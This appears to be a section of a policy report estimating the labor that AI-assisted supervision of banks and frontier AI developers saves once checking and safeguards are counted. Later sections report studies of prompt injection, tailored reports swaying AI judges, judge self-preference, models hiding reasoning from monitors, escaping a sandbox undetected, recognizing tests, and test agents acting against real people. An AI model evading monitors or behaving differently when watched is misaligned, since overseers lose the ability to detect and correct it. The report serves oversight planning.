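A simple formula brings these cases together. Let *a* be the share of working hours that AI can take over, *s* the number of times faster the work goes with AI, and *c* the time people spend checking the results, as a share of the hours the work used to take. Then:

**remaining labor = (1 − a) + a/s + a × c**

The remaining labor is the sum of the work AI can't do, the time people still spend running the tools, and the time they spend checking. If AI can take over half the hours, works ten times as fast, and needs checking that takes 10 percent of the hours it took over, the remaining labor is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 60 percent of the original. If checking takes 40 percent of those hours instead, 75 percent of the labor remains.

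| Share of hours AI can take | Checking takes 10% | Checking takes 40% | Checking takes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 75% | 40% | 63% | 93% |
| 90% | 28% | 55% | 91% |

The table assumes that AI is ten times as fast as people, but a much faster tool would barely reduce the remaining labor. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* reports that AI models judged the quality of medical studies about 49 times as fast as people, based on human times from earlier research. Raising the speed-up from 10 to 49 cuts the remaining labor in the first example only from 60 to 56 percent. The second term is already small at ten times the speed, so nearly all the remaining labor is checking and work that AI can't do.

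Speed also saves little labor if the output is poor. *Human researchers are superior to large language models* compared six models from 2025 with people writing a review of medical research. One stage took the people about 30 hours and each model five minutes, which is about 360 times as fast. The paper rated two of the six results average and four bad. If a person has to read a bad result and then redo the work, *c* is greater than 1 and using AI takes more labor than not using it.

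By this formula, one person could do the work of ten only if AI took over at least 90 percent of the hours, and 90 percent would be enough only if the AI took no time to run and its work needed no checking. If checking took 10 percent of the old hours, AI would have to take over all the work, even if it ran instantly. In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, Hsu cites an estimate by Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson that AI could augment roughly half of the work at the Federal Reserve. If *a* is one half, supervisors could do at most twice as much of the same work. The true share could be lower, because AI can help with a task without taking it over, or higher, because models have improved since the estimate.

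Hsu expects the remaining staff time to go to jobs that are partly new. "Integrators" would be experienced supervisors who teach the tools how the agency works in practice, including which data sources to distrust. "Builders" would be examiners who make their own tools by describing them to an AI. Hsu once made a simple tool covering US anti-money-laundering rules while speaking on a conference panel. "Trust engineers" would test the tools and protect them from errors and attacks.

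These are predictions, and the formula leaves out the labor in all three jobs. Integrators may be the hardest to find. Hsu thinks the best integrators will be the most experienced people, who are often the most skeptical of AI at first. An agency also needs those people to train its recruits and check what the tools produce.

The next table applies the formula to the invented team of 16 for one frontier developer. It assumes that AI works ten times as fast as staff, and the other shares are guesses. Checking takes longest for incidents because the developer may dispute the findings.

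| Task | Hours without AI | Share AI takes | Checking | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing major releases | 10,000 | 50% | 20% | 6,500 |
| Monitoring all year | 7,405 | 60% | 20% | 4,295 |
| Examining subjects in depth | 4,500 | 30% | 30% | 3,690 |
| Investigating incidents | 1,500 | 60% | 40% | 1,050 |
| **All tasks** | **23,405** | | | **15,535** |

The team would need 10.5 direct FTE instead of 15.8, about a third less. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate, that would save $2.7 million a year, before subtracting the cost of computing and of the people who maintain the tools.

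### Cheaper analysis and the work it creates

The formula holds the amount of supervisory work constant, but supervisors may well do more once each piece takes less time. In the last example, the whole saving would disappear if the team took on 51 percent more work of every kind.

Data requests are the easiest thing to increase. The ECB has a tool called CASPER that lets supervisors run their own quick data collections on top of banks' regular reports. Suppose a supervisor spends 40 hours on each monthly report from a developer, or 480 hours a year, and AI cuts the time per report to 24 hours. If the supervisor then asks for weekly reports, the total rises to 624 hours a year, even if each report takes only 12 hours. The developer also has to prepare 40 more reports a year, a cost that doesn't appear in the supervisor's budget.

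Automated tests can also create more work for people. A computer can run ten times as many audits with little extra labor, but if the judge model still passes 5 percent of transcripts to people, they will have ten times as many to read. Each real problem they find then creates further work. The version of the estimate that counted corrections allowed for 40 demands a year at 30 hours each, so finding twice as many problems would add 1,200 hours, or 0.8 FTE.

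Dohotaru and colleagues expect AI to make possible some checks that used to take too long to attempt. Because nobody did these checks before, AI saves no time on them, and any time people spend on them is extra. Most of the 1,554 conversations in the Petri trial were probably of this kind, since no supervisor would have paid people to conduct them all by hand.

More labor isn't a failure if it goes to finding and fixing real problems, but it means a government can't count on AI to shrink the budget unless it also limits what supervisors do with the time they save. The ECB intends to reinvest its gains, while the OCC is reducing its staff by 21 percent in 2026. If AI did a task in a tenth of the time and checking took another tenth, the OCC would need AI to take over about a quarter of its hours to keep doing the same work.

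### When firms use AI too

Firms' own use of AI gives supervisors more to read. Machado says banks increasingly draft their submissions with AI while supervisors increasingly review them with AI, so the real risks could stay hidden from both. His remedies include sampling raw data and questioning anything that looks too neat, which take staff time. A firm can now produce a 300-page answer almost as easily as a 30-page one. A supervisor could limit the length of submissions but would have more trouble limiting their number or complexity. RAPS reports in *DIA* that FDA officials have noticed more submissions that use both AI and data from ordinary medical care.

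AI is also a new subject for supervisors to examine. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) notes that more than 90 percent of ECB-supervised banks use AI tools. The ECB told every bank it supervises to submit a plan by the end of October for dealing with the risks of frontier AI, mainly cyberattacks, and its staff are now assessing the plans. At an assumed 40 hours per plan, assessing plans from the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly would take 4,400 hours, or 3 FTE for a year.

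Danielsson's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* goes further and proposes that authorities track which AI each division of a bank uses, how the bank's systems were trained and who supplied them, which would mean more filings. It also proposes linking the authorities' AI directly to the banks' AI to test how the banks' systems would respond to a shock. This might replace some written questions, but the authorities would need people to run it. Danielsson thinks the authorities are in an arms race with the private sector and currently seem set to lose it.

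Frontier developers use AI to build their next models, which could raise the supervisory workload more than anything described above. If a speedup like the one METR found at Anthropic doubled the number of major releases from four to eight a year, the team would need 14.9 direct FTE with AI tools, almost as many as the 15.8 it needed for four releases without AI tools.

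## How AI-assisted supervision can fail and what the safeguards cost

The estimate that AI tools would save the example team 5.3 FTE allows about 2,650 hours a year for checking the tools' output. That may be too little, because some failures are quick to catch but others take a very long time.

### Wrong answers and the cost of rechecking

The FDA reviewer who found that Elsa had cited a nonexistent document could check the citation by searching for the document. A wrong summary of a real document is harder to catch because someone has to read the original. If a tool summarizes a developer's 300-page safety report and leaves out a failed test, the supervisors never ask about the test, and the model goes on sale. If the tool instead invents a failed test, the supervisors demand an unnecessary correction and lose some credibility with the developer.

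Such errors are not rare on specialized questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model got 9.5 percent of the questions wrong. A supervisor's questions could be easier or harder, so the supervisor needs to measure the accuracy of its own tools.

It can do that by having people redo a random sample of the tool's work. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* × *n* is about 3. So if people recheck *n* cases and find no error, they can be 95 percent confident that:

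**error rate < 3 / n**

The table assumes half an hour per case.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases, all correct | Hours | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 30 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 300 | 150 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 15,000 | 10 |

Establishing a bound of 1 percent takes 150 hours for each kind of task and each version of the model. A team that uses its tools for five kinds of task and changes the underlying model twice a year needs 1,500 hours a year, more than half of its checking time.

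The formula also holds only if the checkers find no errors and would have recognized any that were there. If they find one error in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. If they miss 30 percent of errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did with rare targets, they must check about 430 cases without finding an error to rule out a 1 percent error rate.

Random checks miss a tool's rare failures, just as they miss a few dangerous deployers among thousands. Suppose a tool searches a million transcripts of an AI agent's work and passes nearly all of them as harmless. People reread a random 3,000 of those and find nothing wrong. The rest could still include up to 1,000 harmful transcripts, and one might be enough to cause a disaster. Random checks are even less reliable against deliberate concealment. If a developer hides one misleading document among 10,000,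 a random sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it. Supervisors therefore also need to select some cases based on the stakes, such as every document behind a decision to release a model.

Planted test cases help more with rare problems, whether they are used to check tools or human reviewers. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with an AI monitor that looked for cheating by other models. They tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. They still treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

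If a tool catches 97 of 100 planted cases, its users know how well it finds the kinds of problem they thought to plant, but not how well it finds others. Writing 100 realistic cases a year, at three hours each, would take 300 hours.

### People who defer to the tool

People learn to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. An examiner who has confirmed 200 correct answers may approve the next one in seconds. If that answer is a wrong "no problem found", it becomes the team's official conclusion.

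People can develop this trust quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists misled by wrong suggestions had first seen only ten suggestions, all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for supervision because the answers most worth checking often take the longest to check.

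*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether a label alone changes how people treat a mistake. Over 1,300 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong grade and were told that either another teacher or an AI system had assigned it. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, teachers were much less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. Younger and more technologically confident teachers deferred the most, and an agency supervising AI would probably hire many people like them. Teachers corrected overly lenient grades about equally often under either label. If examiners behave the same way, the AI label would lead to more false findings against firms than missed problems, and firms would have good reason to contest those findings.

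Human oversight doesn't reliably correct a biased AI tool. The EU Policy Lab (2025) had HR and banking professionals make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed advice from a discriminatory system just as often as advice from one designed to be fair.

Other studies are more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the experiments showing this bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of it was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. In a hospital trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. Bank examiners working on familiar subjects may resemble these experts, but supervisors of frontier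 AI will more often face questions on which nobody has much experience.

A warning is the cheapest safeguard. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 percent of people who were warned reported noticing the AI's errors, compared with 81.6 percent of those who were not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and noticing that a tool makes errors is easier than catching each one.

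A stronger safeguard is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that this reduces overreliance, whereas explanations of the AI's answers can increase overreliance unless they make the answers easy to verify. Deciding first gives up most of the time the tool saves, so a team could realistically do this only for a sample. In the example team, AI takes over about 11,700 hours of work, and doing a tenth of that by hand would take 1,170 hours, or 0.8 FTE.

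### Models that make the same mistakes

Supervisors could avoid some of this checking by using a second model to review the first, but that works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

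Suppose each of two models misses a share *p* of real problems, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is:

**both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

If two AI supervisors each miss 10 percent of problems and their errors are independent, both miss the same problem 1 percent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.46 among 15 frontier models on one set of questions. At that correlation, both miss about 5 percent of problems, so adding the second supervisor cuts misses by about half instead of by 90 percent.

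Adding more models helps even less than this correlation suggests. All 15 models were wrong together on 3.3 percent of the questions, while a standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 0.1 percent. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per provider. In the test on Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not reliably select the correct answer.

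People seem to differ from each other more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If a person's misses had a correlation of 0.2 with the model's, both would miss the same 2.8 percent.

Models may also grade similar models too generously. An AI judge that shares the blind spots of the model it grades would mark wrong answers as right, and supervisors would overestimate the model. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two had scored 41 and 51 percent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after the researchers accounted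 for accuracy.

Most later tests also found this bias, but its size varied. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges preferred their own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family favoritism in answers from three models. A supervisor therefore can't correct for its judge's bias by assuming a known amount and subtracting it.

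Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' choice of winner 55 percent of the time. The judges were small, older models, and newer ones are probably more consistent. A supervisor can run every comparison in both orders at little cost, but people then have to settle the cases where the results conflict.

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and judged model against known answers. A team that has already rechecked 1,500 cases by hand can reuse them to test a second judge. Reading the second judge's output on those cases, at ten minutes each, would take 250 hours.

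### Tools from a supervised company

The best model available to supervisors may come from the company they supervise. Apart from any favoritism toward the company's own models, supervisors would face the risk that the company raises its prices, withdraws a version or restricts how customers use it. If that happened during a 60-day release review, the team would have to finish late or examine less. Supervisors might also soften a finding to keep their access, much as critics fear that free access to models makes outside evaluators cautious.

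Direct evidence of such pressure on supervisors is scarce. Bank regulators take the general problem seriously. For example, the European Banking Authority plans to monitor banks' reliance on outside AI vendors, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). It would be odd for supervisors to monitor their own reliance less closely.

A supervisor can protect itself with a second supplier and a contract that fixes prices and requires notice before a model changes. The 250 hours spent testing a second judge would also prepare that judge as a backup. But if the second supplier is a rival developer, the supervisor can't safely send it the first developer's secrets. For the most sensitive material, the supervisor would need to run a model on its own computers, even if that model is less capable.

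### Reports written for the tool

Once firms know that software reads their reports first, they have a reason to tailor the reports to it. A report might state confidently that an earlier review found a safeguard effective. If the tool gives that statement too much weight, it approves the safeguard and no person checks further.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier check can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the underlying evidence. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims is only a partial fix, because it can also remove helpful corrections. American Banker's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* warns of prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows text it reads as if it were an instruction. An agent that can send messages or change records could then do more damage than a tool that only writes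 summaries.

Supervisors could run the tool once on the evidence alone and once with the firm's own account, and have a person examine any difference between the results. This takes mostly computing time. They could also compare each monthly report with 20 raw records chosen at random. At 15 minutes per record, this takes 60 hours a year. It is one of the least time-consuming safeguards and is useful against misleading reports of any kind.

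### Leaks

A tool that searches all of a supervisor's information makes that information easier to find, both for the supervisor and for anyone who breaks into the tool. It might hold several developers' training methods and a list of their unfixed security flaws. After a leak, developers would share less, and supervisors would miss problems they used to catch.

Keeping each developer's data separate limits the damage, but it makes it harder to ask several developers the same question and compare their answers. Such comparisons are one of the cheaper protections against capture.

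The institute's experience shows how much labor security can take. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyberattack tests had taken sustained action against real people. No developer's secrets leaked, but the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says multiple teams then worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test designs. By October 1 the institute could resume most of its evaluations. If 15 people had worked on this for six weeks, the work would have taken 1.7 FTE over the year, in addition to the delay in testing. Routine security for one small supervisory team might take half an engineer's time, or 740 hours a year.

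### Decisions nobody can explain

Suppose an agency's AI tool gives a developer's monitoring system a high risk score, the agency demands changes because of it, and the developer appeals. If nobody can say which evidence produced the score, the agency has to withdraw or defend the finding without knowing whether it is right. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and the argument applies to an agency's own tools as well as to the models it supervises.

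The remedy is mostly good recordkeeping. For each demand, a named person would write out the reasons from the underlying evidence and save the tool's output, its version and the instructions it received. An explanation the tool generates afterwards is a poor substitute, because it may sound convincing without describing how the tool reached its answer. The records would take 120 hours a year, assuming 40 demands at three hours each. Having someone who didn't work on the case decide each appeal would add 160 hours, assuming four appeals at 40 hours each.

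### Supervised models are becoming harder to read

AI monitors work best when the agent they watch leaves a readable record of what it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which AISI published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

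One of these properties is visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarizes the report's main results. Without writing out its work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The report doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary use.

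In another test, the institute told models to escape a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models were clearly more likely than earlier ones to escape without triggering an alarm. The strongest result came from a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, which still refused to try in 64 percent of runs.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. In one prerelease evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an evaluation. This doesn't mean it behaved differently, but if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, supervisors could approve it based on behavior they won't see in real use.

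The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has said the same of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

Supervisors need more time per transcript if they have to work out an agent's intentions from its actions instead of reading its written reasoning. If that raises the review time from five minutes to 20, reviewing 1,200 transcripts a year takes 300 extra hours. Supervisors would also need records of how models behave in real work, since tests alone would be less informative. If a developer gave evaluators access only to a test version, they could not compare its test results with those records.

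### People fail too

Holding AI tools to a standard that human supervisors don't meet would be unfair, because people also misread documents, get tired and drift toward the views of the firms they supervise.

Human corrections can also make things worse. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes research in which American judges who received risk scores from an algorithm commonly overruled it in ways that hurt defendants. A later study found that following the algorithm would have put considerably fewer people in jail without making the public less safe. But people can improve on even a very accurate tool. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a lending study in which loan officers did so by correcting a few specific errors and otherwise mostly agreeing with the algorithm.

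The useful comparison is therefore between whole supervision systems. Suppose people have time to read 5 percent of a developer's transcripts and recognize 90 percent of the harmful ones they read, so they find 4.5 percent of all the harmful transcripts. Suppose instead that an AI tool reads everything and flags 80 percent of the harmful transcripts, and people confirm 80 percent of those. Together they find 64 percent, about 14 times as many, even though the tool and the people checking its flags each recognize a smaller share of the harmful transcripts they see than the people working alone.

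This argument is strong for ordinary mistakes, which are most of what a supervisor will see. It is weaker when someone or something is trying to avoid detection, for two reasons. First, a tool that finds 80 percent of harmful transcripts on average might find almost none of a particular kind, and a capable agent might produce mostly that kind. Second, teams that all use the same model will miss the same kinds of problems at every firm, whereas human examiners make different errors, so one may notice what another misses.

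An agency could measure the difference an AI tool makes by giving the same 200 past cases with known outcomes to two groups, one with the tool and one without it. If each case takes two hours to prepare and each group spends half an hour on it, the test would take 600 hours. The agency should count missed problems and false findings separately, and include some cases that experts designed to fool both groups.

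### How much of the saving remains

The table adds up the safeguards for the example team, using the same invented times.

| Safeguard | Hours per year | Could several teams share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random rechecks of five kinds of task, for two versions of the model | 1,500 | Yes |
| Writing 100 planted cases | 300 | Yes |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, for a tenth of its work | 1,170 | No |
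| Testing a second model | 250 | Yes |
| Comparing monthly reports with raw records | 60 | No |
| Data security | 740 | Yes |
| Written reasons and appeals | 280 | No |
| Reviewing transcripts without readable reasoning | 300 | No |
| Comparing staff with and without the tool | 600 | Yes |
| **Total** | **5,200** | |

The safeguards add 3.5 FTE, about two-thirds of the 5.3 FTE that the tools saved. If the random rechecks came out of the 2,650 hours already set aside for checking, the safeguards would add only 2.5 FTE. Lowering the error limit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent for just one of the five kinds of task would take another 2,700 hours and eliminate the remaining saving of 1.8 FTE.

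The result depends more on whether teams share tools and work than on any other assumption. If teams for ten developers used the same tools and divided the common work equally, the safeguards would take about 1.5 FTE per developer and leave a saving of 3.9 FTE. All ten teams would then have the same blind spot, so it would be worth using part of that saving for a few examiners who work without the shared tools.
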